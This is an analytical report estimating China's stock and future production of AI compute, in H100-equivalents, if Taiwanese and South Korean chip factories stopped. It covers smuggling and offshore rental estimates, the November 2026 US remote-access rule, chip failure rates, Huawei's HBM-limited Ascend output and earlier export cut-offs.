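Epoch AI gives a much lower number, estimating that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That would be a little over one million H100e out of a world total of about 20 million. ChinaTalk, using the same world total, wrote that China had access to more than an eighth of it.

The two figures are compatible, because Epoch AI counts only Huawei's Ascends and the Nvidia and AMD chips sold officially to China. ChinaTalk's figures for those categories come to about 1.16 million H100e. The remaining 1.7 million in ChinaTalk's total consists of smuggled chips, offshore compute and about 200,000 H100e from smaller Chinese chip designers. ChinaTalk took most of its legal import and Huawei figures from Epoch AI, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

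Epoch AI separately estimates smuggling at 660,000 H100e, which is higher than ChinaTalk's figure. It looked at both ends of the trade. On the export side, it collected allegations of diverted or missing chips, totaling nearly 300,000 H100e, then adjusted for false claims and undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, and its median estimate from the export side was about 530,000 H100e.

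On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of black-market vendors by the volume each might sell and got about 700,000. The combined range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI also assumed more Blackwells, Nvidia's strongest generation at the time, than ChinaTalk did. Both estimates for 2025 are between 200,000 and 300,000 chips, but ChinaTalk's average chip is worth about 1.4 H100e and Epoch AI's about 1.7.

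Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's would raise the stock inside China from 1.8 million to 2 million H100e, and the total from 2.8 million to about 3 million.

The estimates of offshore compute differ far more. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The two ends come from different methods:

- **The upper end** is the amount of computing power that anyone could rent. King started with the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 and removed sales to China and to companies that do not run clouds, which left about 16 million. Removing the capacity set aside for American frontier labs left 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller owners reduced it to about 9 million.
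- **The lower end** is what journalists and company statements indicate that Chinese firms rent.

The upper end would be true only if Chinese companies rented every available chip, so it is a ceiling and should not be averaged with the lower end. King thinks the real figure is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. But press reports cannot cover every contract, so ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million is also believable.

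Both figures are also becoming outdated. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s (about 37,500 H100e) owned by a Japanese cloud provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A later deal with Oracle would give Tencent 100,000 accelerators in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware. If they are Blackwells, the lease would equal about 250,000 H100e, a quarter of ChinaTalk's total offshore estimate.

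### Chips in China and chips abroad

If TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all stopped production, the roughly 1.8 million H100e inside China would go on working, including Huawei's 910Cs.

The offshore chips would also keep working, but Chinese companies could lose access to them. Their owners are mostly foreign cloud companies, which have to follow American export rules if they want to keep buying Nvidia chips. American rules already require a licence to export advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company's operations in another country, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. Chinese companies avoided this restriction by renting chips from foreign owners, which Carnegie described as legal in May 2026.

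That changed on 19 November 2026, when a new US Commerce Department rule took effect. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. This equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

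A cluster of 750 H100s is far smaller than those Chinese developers have leased. The rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster between linked sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users.

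Some Chinese companies contacted data centre operators in Southeast Asia to reserve capacity before Washington imposed restrictions, according to Head Topics' *Chinese AI Firms Seek Overseas Nvidia Capacity*. The House of Representatives had passed a separate bill on remote access in January by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not yet voted on it.

Suppliers have also tightened their terms, although reports disagree on how far. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to provide at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese firms, with existing leases unaffected. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that, after the new rule, some sellers were refusing to supply neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) that rented any capacity to Chinese firms.

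These measures work mainly because data centre operators want more Nvidia chips. If Taiwan's factories had stopped, there would be few new chips to withhold, and an operator in Malaysia might decide that keeping its Chinese customers was worth more than the chance to buy them. The US government would then need other tools, such as financial sanctions or a ban on repairs and spare parts. It would probably use them in a war over Taiwan, but Chinese customers might not lose access as quickly as expected from the rule alone.

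Commercial pressure could have a similar effect, because Chinese customers without long contracts would have to compete for capacity with American developers who had also lost their supply of new accelerators. But many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years, according to Carnegie, so they would have a claim to their chips even if rental prices rose sharply.

Chinese firms also need a network connection to use offshore compute, and no published estimate covers how much they could still use if a conflict damaged undersea cables. Training would probably suffer less than inference, because most of the data moves between chips inside the data centre and engineers need only a modest link to supervise the run. Inference for users in China from data centres in Malaysia requires a constant connection.

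ChinaTalk's supply-side article argued that delays in sending data over long distances make offshore chips unsuitable for large training runs. A reader objected that these delays should not prevent training and that restrictions on sending Chinese user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The reader seems to be right about the delays, since Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest models.

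Losing all offshore access would cut ChinaTalk's total by 36 per cent, from 2.8 to 1.8 million H100e. With King's lower figure for rented chips, the cut would be about 27 per cent. The loss could happen within weeks, even if no factories were damaged.

### How fast the remaining chips would fail

Nobody has published a measured rate of permanent failure for data-centre accelerators. The available studies record errors and interruptions, many of which a restart or repair can fix.

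*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, cites an earlier finding that a cluster of 3,000 Nvidia accelerators ran for 56.6 hours between failures at its best. At that rate, the cluster would have about 155 failures a year, and would lose about 5 per cent of its accelerators annually if each failure destroyed one. The true loss is probably lower, since many failures do not destroy anything.

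Training is interrupted much more often than chips need replacing. Meta's OPT-175B run, on 992 A100s, needed more than 105 restarts, or about one every 14 hours. That rate is equivalent to about 63 interruptions a year for every 100 chips. Meta clearly did not lose 63 per cent of its chips a year, so the interruption rate is a poor measure of chip losses.

*Story of Two GPUs* (2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, an American research supercomputer with several types of Nvidia accelerator. The memory ran more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the accelerator hardware. The least reliable component was a small control processor that Nvidia had recently added. It is part of the logic die, so a repair shop cannot replace it separately, and a permanent fault there would require a new accelerator.

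The study also projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent more hardware than the work itself requires, to cover for machines that are out of service. This is a reserve, not a yearly loss. A Chinese developer with no new supply might therefore need to keep another 500 to 2,000 accelerators in reserve for a training cluster of 10,000.

No measured replacement rate is available, so the table below uses three assumed annual rates. The 1 per cent rate is for a well-maintained stock in which most faults can be repaired. The 5 per cent rate is based on counting every failure in the 3,000-accelerator cluster as permanent. The 10 per cent rate allows for old chips, heavy use and no help from the manufacturer. All three cases start with the 1.8 million H100e inside China and assume no additions.

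| Assumed permanent loss per year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.78 million | 1.75 million | 1.71 million |
| 5% | 1.71 million | 1.54 million | 1.39 million |
| 10% | 1.62 million | 1.31 million | 1.06 million |

Even at 10 per cent a year, chip failures would take more than four years to remove as much computing power as losing all offshore access would. They would also be minor compared with the lack of new chips. Failures would become important only if the interruption lasted most of a decade or if they mainly affected the best chips.

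The second possibility is a concern because the smuggled Blackwells and H100s are among the best training chips in China and Nvidia does not service them. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how easily other engineers can repair Nvidia hardware. If smuggled chips failed at 10 per cent a year and the rest at 5 per cent, the stock inside China would still be about 1.3 million H100e after five years, but the smuggled part would have shrunk from 452,000 to about 267,000.

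Owners could also slow the decline by taking parts from dead servers and keeping chips they would normally replace. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave will retire nothing in 2026 because demand for older accelerators is strong. Chinese owners would have an even stronger reason to keep old chips running after the loss of the Taiwanese and Korean factories.

All of these measurements come from Nvidia hardware. Huawei's Ascends make up nearly 40 per cent of the computing power inside China, and no comparable failure data has been published for them. Huawei can service its own chips, which is an advantage over smuggled Nvidia ones, but a replacement 910C would have to come from its shrinking stockpile. A failed network switch could also put working Ascends out of use, and Huawei may depend on TSMC for the chips in those switches.

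## Models of what China could produce alone

If the Taiwanese and South Korean factories stopped, Chinese developers would have the chips they already use and whatever new ones Chinese factories could make. Huawei has never built accelerators at scale without foreign logic dies or foreign memory, so any estimate of all-Chinese production comes from a model. Epoch AI has published the most detailed one. It assumes that Huawei will run out of HBM first, and calculates how many Ascend chips Huawei could build with the memory available from each source combined.

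### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would equal about 880,000 H100e. The last column of the table is a rough calculation that counts each Ascend 950 as 0.5 H100e and each 910C as 0.77.

| Chip | Units | Source of memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
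| 910C | 430,000 | HBM stockpile, which lasted longer because of smuggling in 2025 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |

Just over 500,000 of these chips contain foreign HBM, and they provide more than 40 per cent of the computing power. Without those chips, Huawei would make about 990,000 chips, or 500,000 H100e. The 500,000 figure is a better starting point than 880,000 for estimating what Huawei could produce after the loss of South Korean memory.

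In Epoch AI's model, Huawei's HBM stockpile runs out in 2026, so the company could not repeat that year's output of 910Cs. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and the TSMC dies by the middle of 2026. On either estimate, Huawei would enter a war in 2027 or later without the reserves that supported its production in 2024 and 2025.

Epoch AI took half of the 1.5 million units from a press report on Huawei's plans for the 950PR instead of modeling them from factory capacity. It notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. But both numbers depend on Huawei's plans, so the match is weak evidence that its factories can make that many chips. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in the first half of 2026, so Huawei would have to ship more than 900,000 in the second half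 to reach 1.5 million.

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are the most doubtful part of the 2026 estimate, since reports in November still found no Chinese company making HBM in volume. Without those chips, the total would fall by only about 14 per cent, to roughly 760,000 H100e. A lack of Chinese HBM would lower the estimates for later years much more, because by then almost all production depends on it.

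### From memory wafers to finished accelerators

The chain begins with the number of wafers CXMT uses for HBM. Epoch AI took these figures from SemiAnalysis. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) present them in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* and check them against CXMT's filings for its stock market listing. The table also includes Patel and colleagues' estimate, which they call conservative, of SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and finer logic. All figures after 2025 are forecasts.

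| Wafers a month at year-end | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT, all memory | 265,000 | 350,000 | 420,000 | 500,000 |
| CXMT, HBM only | 5,000 | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| SMIC, advanced logic | 45,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | no estimate |

CXMT used only about 2 per cent of its wafers for HBM at the end of 2025. It had a commercial reason to favour ordinary memory, which is currently more profitable than HBM. Its operating margin reached about 70 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely from ordinary memory. Wang and colleagues expect HBM's share of wafers to rise to 20 per cent by 2028, partly because they assume the Chinese government will push for it. A war would give the government a stronger reason to push, but Chinese makers of phones, computers and servers would want the same wafers because they would have lost Samsung and SK Hynix as suppliers.

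Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 can be roughly reconstructed by hand:

1. With a five-month lag between wafer and finished Ascend, the chips finished in 2026 come from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026.
2. Suppose CXMT started 5,000 HBM wafers a month until December 2025, then increased the number steadily towards 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. It would have started about 111,000 wafers in those twelve months.
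3. Huawei gets 75 per cent of them, or 83,000. XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei, which adds 11,000.
4. The 240,000 950DTs have 96 gigabytes of memory each, in four stacks of 24 gigabytes. That is 960,000 stacks.
5. Dividing 960,000 stacks by 94,000 wafers gives about ten finished stacks per wafer.

Each of those stacks has eight memory dies, so about 80 dies from each wafer end up in working accelerators. Assuming a wafer holds 400 such dies, the overall yield is about 20 per cent. That is believable for a company in its first year of volume production, because the losses multiply. If each layer of a stack had a 95 per cent chance of working, only about two thirds of eight-layer stacks would work. Huawei's packaging partners then have to join four good stacks to two good logic dies.

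The 2026 estimate also depends on how quickly CXMT increases production during the year. Epoch AI reports that its timing assumptions cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would be if CXMT ran 30,000 wafers a month all year. The steady increase assumed above cuts it to a little under a third. Epoch AI therefore probably assumes a slower start, which would imply about 12 stacks per wafer instead of ten.

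A longer production time would reduce output most in the early years. If production took eight months instead of five, the 2026 chips would come from about 77,000 CXMT wafers, and Huawei could make about 165,000 950DTs. The same delay would reduce the number of wafers by only 14 per cent in 2028, because CXMT's output would be growing by a smaller percentage. Production time would also delay any emergency increase, so even if CXMT switched production lines to HBM on the first day of a war, Huawei would get no extra accelerators for at least five months.

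Other estimates of Chinese HBM production in 2026 are higher. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.6 million stacks for all Chinese chip designers, if 20 per cent of packages fail. The two estimates are close, but they are not independent, because both draw on SemiAnalysis's work.

AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* gives a much larger estimate, 7 million dies. It must mean stacks, because it also says this would be enough for about 600,000 chips with eight stacks each. To make 7 million stacks from the 122,000 wafers in the calculation above, CXMT and XMC would need more than 450 good dies per wafer, but a wafer is assumed to hold only 400. They could reach the higher estimate only by using several times as many wafers for HBM as Wang and colleagues believe they do.

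### Chinese-made HBM up to 2030

Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM, without stockpiles, smuggling or the slower memory in the 950PR. In this scenario, Huawei's output rises to just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1 per cent of what Nvidia would make. Even at the ends of the uncertainty ranges most favourable to Huawei, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much.

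The table below extends the hand calculation to 2028, using Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls to 70 per cent in 2027 and 65 per cent in 2028. It keeps the yield and the memory per H100e at their 2026 levels.

| Year | CXMT wafers behind that year's chips | Wafers for Huawei, with XMC's | Huawei's output at 2026 yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 111,000 | 94,000 | 120,000 H100e |
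| 2027 | 385,000 | 308,000 | 400,000 H100e |
| 2028 | 726,000 | 544,000 | 700,000 H100e |

More wafers therefore account for about 700,000 H100e of the 2028 estimate. The rest has to come from better yields, which Epoch AI expects, or from chips that need less memory per unit of computing power. If CXMT added production lines but did not stack memory more reliably, Huawei's output in 2028 would probably be about a third lower than the published figure.

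Huawei's share falls because Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba want the same HBM for their own accelerators. Chinese developers can use those accelerators too, so Huawei's output alone understates what China could make. The other designers would get 35 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2028, nearly half as much as Huawei would get from CXMT and XMC together. If they used it as efficiently as Huawei, total Chinese output would be about 1.5 million H100e.

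Huawei's output looks better when measured by memory bandwidth, how fast the chips can read their memory. Epoch AI estimates that the chips with Chinese HBM would together have as much memory bandwidth as 300,000 H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028.

Epoch AI gives a much rougher scenario for 2030, in which Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e. Chinese companies would have to start 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30 per cent of them for HBM. Two million is four times the total capacity that Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have at the end of 2028, and some estimates for the whole Chinese industry in 2030 reach 1.4 million.

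The scenario also depends on the Ascend 980, a chip for which Huawei has published no specifications. Epoch AI assumes it will have eight times the computing power of the Ascend 950 and 384 gigabytes of HBM. That is about 95 gigabytes per H100e, compared with 190 for the 950DT. If Huawei needed as much memory per H100e as it does now, the same HBM would support only 6 to 9 million H100e.

### Whether logic or memory sets the limit

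In September 2025, Patel and colleagues argued that SMIC would soon be able to make far more Ascend dies than Huawei could use. They estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every die, but only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM. They also pointed out that in trade talks Beijing had asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but had not asked for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. Beijing would probably have asked for those instead if it thought logic was the main shortage.

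Patel and colleagues correctly forecast a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but they wrongly expected China to make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025. By the middle of 2026, Huawei was on course to make more, because the 950PR allowed it to work around the shortage.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts more weight on logic chips. Huawei's plans showed that the Ascend 950 would be weaker than the 910C, which McGuire sees as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make advanced chips. He also suggests that TSMC might have made nearly all the 910Bs and 910Cs, and SMIC few or none.

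McGuire's forecasts of output are not far from Epoch AI's, although he based them on published estimates of chip numbers and did not model the supply of memory:

| Huawei's output | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 1 million chips, about 640,000 H100e | 2 million chips, about 1 million H100e |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million chips, about 1.3 million H100e | 4 million chips, about 2 million H100e |
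| Epoch AI, all memory sources | 1.5 million chips, about 880,000 H100e | no published figure |

Chinese HBM alone would support about 400,000 H100e in 2027, according to the hand calculation above. McGuire's median case for that year therefore needs either a lot of foreign HBM or a lot of chips like the 950PR.

A rough calculation suggests that the supply of logic dies did not limit production in 2026, even if SMIC's yields were poor. Epoch AI's mix includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need about 2.7 million good dies if 20 per cent of packages fail. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. If 35 per cent of them work, the rate implied by Epoch AI's assumption about Huawei's phone chips, SMIC needs about 4,500 wafers a month for the 950s. The 910Cs would need about 6,200 more if SMIC made all their dies and only 18 per cent worked. The total is less than a quarter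 of the 45,000 wafers a month that SMIC could process at the end of 2025.

The yields are the weakest part of this calculation. The only reported figure is old. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) cites the Financial Times for a yield of nearly 40 per cent on what were then Huawei's latest AI chips, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. Some of those chips probably contained dies from TSMC. It is also unclear how much of SMIC's advanced capacity can run the N+3 process that the 950 uses. But the yield on the 950's dies would have to be as low as about 5 per cent for them to take up most of SMIC's capacity.

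The 950's smaller dies therefore explain McGuire's evidence better. They limit how powerful each chip can be, but SMIC can still make enough of these dies to use up all the available HBM.

A war over Taiwan would change this balance, because SMIC has spare capacity partly thanks to TSMC. Patel and colleagues point out that TSMC makes the processors for Oppo and Xiaomi phones, for example, so SMIC does not have to supply the whole Chinese phone industry. At the size and yield of Huawei's phone chips, every 100 million processors a year would take up about 26,000 SMIC wafers a month, more than twice what the Ascends needed in the calculation above. The government would have to choose between using SMIC's capacity for phones and using it for AI, and it could well choose AI.

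Logic would also become the limit if Chinese companies obtained much more HBM. At 2026 yields, one SMIC wafer provides enough dies for about 20 Ascend 950s, or 10 H100e. Making 1 million H100e a year would take about 8,000 wafers a month, which SMIC could easily supply. The 12 to 18 million H100e in the 2030 scenario would take 100,000 to 150,000 wafers a month, more than SMIC's expected capacity in 2027. Denser chips and better yields would reduce that number, and Patel and colleagues expect Huawei to add factories of its own. For its estimates up to 2028, Epoch AI assumes that HBM is always the limit, and it treats the estimates as upper bounds if logic or packaging runs short first.

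### What an accelerator without HBM can do

If South Korean memory disappeared and CXMT made HBM slowly, Huawei could still build chips like the 950PR. A language model answers a request in two stages, which affects how useful these chips would be. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token.

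As a simplified example, suppose that a model uses 40 billion one-byte weights for each token and that the chip does two operations per weight. The 950PR can do 1,000 trillion operations a second and read 1.6 terabytes a second.

- **Prefill:** A prompt of 4,000 tokens takes 320 trillion operations, or about 0.32 seconds. The chip reads the weights only once, which takes 0.025 seconds. Faster memory would hardly help.
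- **Decode:** One token for one user takes 80 billion operations, or 0.00008 seconds, but reading the weights still takes 0.025 seconds. The arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

Operators reduce this waste by serving many users with each pass through the weights. In this example, the 950PR would need about 300 users at once before the arithmetic took as long as reading the weights. The 950DT, which reads 4 terabytes a second, would need 125. But the chip also has to store and read a separate record of each user's conversation, so a very large group of users can exhaust its memory or slow it down further. Each user would get at most 40 tokens a second from the 950PR and 100 from the 950DT. Real systems spread a model over many chips, which raises these speeds, but the 950PR would still be slower than the same number of 950DTs.

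Huawei therefore designed the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for work that needs more bandwidth. A company with only 950PRs could still run both stages, but it would serve fewer users or answer them more slowly than a company that had both chips and used each for the stage it suits.

Patel and colleagues also consider chips with slower memory unsuitable for large-scale services and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by producing many answers and learning from the results. They say most of the computing power in that kind of training goes to inference, the step that produces the answers.

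Chinese companies nevertheless want less powerful chips for inference. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards at about $11,400 each, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Nvidia reportedly told its partners they might receive only 5 to 10 per cent of what they asked for. The orders suggest that Chinese companies would buy the 950PR, although they might prefer better chips if they could get them.

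SMIC's output, rather than memory, would limit production of the 950PR. The 750,000 chips planned for 2026 need 96 million gigabytes of memory. Assuming a CXMT wafer yields 1,500 gigabytes of ordinary memory, this would take about 5,300 wafers a month, less than 2 per cent of CXMT's capacity at the end of 2026. With 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC could supply dies for about 4.8 million 950PRs a year, or 2.4 million H100e.

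On paper, that is more than twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2028. Huawei's published plans up to 2029 do not include more chips of this kind, but Epoch AI thinks Huawei could change them if the memory shortage is severe enough.

### A 2026 forecast and the H200s that arrived

One forecast from the first half of 2026 was that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents that year, with a 90 per cent range of 150,000 to 600,000. The total includes legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production. The B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, is worth about 3.4 H100e by Epoch AI's performance figures, so the forecast comes to about 1.1 million H100e, with a range of 0.5 to 2 million.

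About 60 per cent of that was to come from legal imports of the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Ascends made in China would provide about 25 per cent, and smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad through intermediaries would make up the rest. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the forecast implied about 650,000 H200s.

Far fewer reached Chinese companies. In July, an American official told Congress that Nvidia had shipped "very few" H200s to mainland China and Hong Kong, according to the South China Morning Post. ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*, which cites the Financial Times. The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive said in November the company had stopped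 shipping these products to China.

Even if five companies received 10,000 H200s each, they would have less than a tenth of the number forecast. The shortfall arose mainly because Beijing restricted imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, even though Washington had approved about ten buyers. The AZB's *600,000 Nvidia H200 Chips Await Shipment to China Amid Beijing’s Import Curbs* cites an earlier report that total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips.

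The forecast also expected Huawei to contribute only about 270,000 H100e, less than a third of Epoch AI's later estimate. The two errors roughly cancel out, because 50,000 H200s, 880,000 H100e of Ascends and the forecast's own figure for the rest still add up to about 1.1 million H100e. But the mix of chips is very different, and much more of it would still be available if Taiwan's factories were lost.

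The missing H200s may already be in Hong Kong, where Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 were waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. If that is right, they have more computing power than all the chips Huawei could have made in 2026 without foreign HBM. Because they are already on Chinese territory, Beijing could let them into the mainland during a war even if TSMC stopped making chips.

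However, Nvidia's accounts make the figure of 600,000 H200s hard to believe. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, including products other than the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. That is only $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, and at an assumed price of $25,000 it would pay for fewer than 100,000. Sales in earlier quarters cannot explain much of the gap if very few chips had shipped by mid-July. A reserve of 100,000 H200s would still equal about a fifth of Huawei's 2026 output without foreign HBM.

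## What happened in earlier cut-offs

Since 2022, the United States, TSMC and China have each cut off some of the chips or parts that Chinese AI developers were buying. These cut-offs are the closest thing to an experiment on losing foreign factories, because supply changed on a known date each time and outsiders can partly see the response. Chinese developers kept training and running models throughout, but mostly on chips that depended on Taiwanese and South Korean factories.

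### The American controls of 2022 and 2023

The US Commerce Department issued its first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. They ended sales of Nvidia's A100 but applied only to chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing the links. Its H800 does 8-bit arithmetic as fast as the H100, so on paper the controls reduced computing power only slightly, although slower links make it less efficient to train a model on many chips.

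On 17 October 2023 the department closed this gap. It replaced the limit on link speed with one on performance density, which is computing speed relative to chip size, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to make it harder to route chips to China through them. Nvidia responded with the much slower H20.

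Chinese customers kept buying from Nvidia. The sales figures below come from Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). They are only a rough guide to AI chip sales, because Nvidia also sells gaming cards and other products in China.

| Year | Nvidia's main AI chips on legal sale in China | Revenue from China | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
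| 2021 | A100 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| 2022 | A100, then A800 | $5.8 billion | 21.5% |
| 2023 | A800 and H800 until the October rule | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2024 | H20 | $17.1 billion | 13% |
| 2025, first nine months | H20, with interruptions | $11.3 billion | 7.6% |

Nvidia's revenue from China fell by about 18 per cent in 2022, then almost tripled over the next two years. China's share of Nvidia's total revenue kept falling only because sales elsewhere grew faster.

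Revenue does not reflect how much weaker the chips had become. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) estimates that roughly one million Nvidia chips were legally delivered in 2024. If all of them were H20s, at 0.15 H100 equivalents (H100e) each, they added about 150,000 H100e. The same number of H800s would have added a million.

Estimates of Huawei's output that year range from 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, in the same article, to 507,000 Ascends, from SemiAnalysis. At about 0.38 H100e per chip, this output equals 76,000 to 190,000 H100e. By 2024, Huawei may therefore have been adding as much rated computing power as Nvidia's legal sales.

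Developers still preferred Nvidia for training. Blablová and Rahman counted 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, and found that more than 90 per cent had used Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips, iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, appeared in January 2024. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and Nvidia's for training.

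### Renting abroad

Chinese companies also rented the chips they could no longer import. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. He also said that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly Meta's worldwide total at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

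For four years, the US government left Chinese companies free to use foreign data centres to train AI models. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that training models for Chinese companies in this way could be a sign of prohibited military uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The department did not ban the practice.

The licensing rule of November 2026 goes much further. A data centre that already has its chips may need permission if it later rents them to Chinese companies above the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers foreign firms that train models for Chinese ones, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

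A forecast by the investment bank Jefferies gives an idea of how large the rental market had become. It expected the rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Epoch AI's figures for smuggled servers imply a price of about $18,000 per H100e. At that price, the lost sales would amount to 2.5 to 3.5 million H100e, far more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all Chinese offshore compute at the end of 2025.

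The forecast may also include sales lost for other reasons, since the rule requires licences for shipments to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia itself expected no loss of revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips.

### TSMC and high-bandwidth memory in late 2024

In November 2024, a few weeks after cutting off Sophgo, TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese clients. Huawei's shipments still rose in 2025 because it had stockpiled TSMC dies.

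The Chinese designer Biren had no such reserve. Its BR100, announced in 2022, was allegedly the fastest chip on the market at the time. But Biren never produced it in large numbers, which Blablová and Rahman attribute to restrictions on TSMC wafers. Biren is much smaller than Huawei, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Huawei's stockpile mattered more than any quick switch to Chinese factories.

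In December 2024 the US government announced that it would bar sales of HBM to China from the end of the month. Once the ban took effect, Chinese buyers had only their stockpiles and smuggled memory.

Huawei also redesigned its chips around the memory it could get. The Ascend 950PR has slower memory, and the 950DT has HBM that Huawei designed itself, according to *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026). The new chips did not arrive until 2026, more than a year after the rule. Huawei could wait because it had enough foreign memory to keep making 910Cs.

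### The H20 stop and the H200 licences

In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20, which froze Chinese orders. Nvidia's chief executive warned that the company would lose $5.5 billion. In July, Nvidia announced that Washington would grant the licences, but sales did not recover. Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over suspected security weaknesses in the H20 and then urged technology companies to stop ordering it, according to Goreja's *China bans foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres amid US tensions*. The H20 later brought in only about $50 million in a quarter when Nvidia's total revenue was $57 billion.

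In December 2025, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20. The formal rule followed in January 2026. According to Financial Express, it limited shipments to China to half the number sold to American customers for domestic use and required independent tests in the United States.

Nvidia planned to deliver the first 40,000 to 80,000 H200 chips from existing stock by mid-February, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). But Beijing had not approved any purchases and was considering a proposal that buyers take a set number of Chinese chips with each H200.

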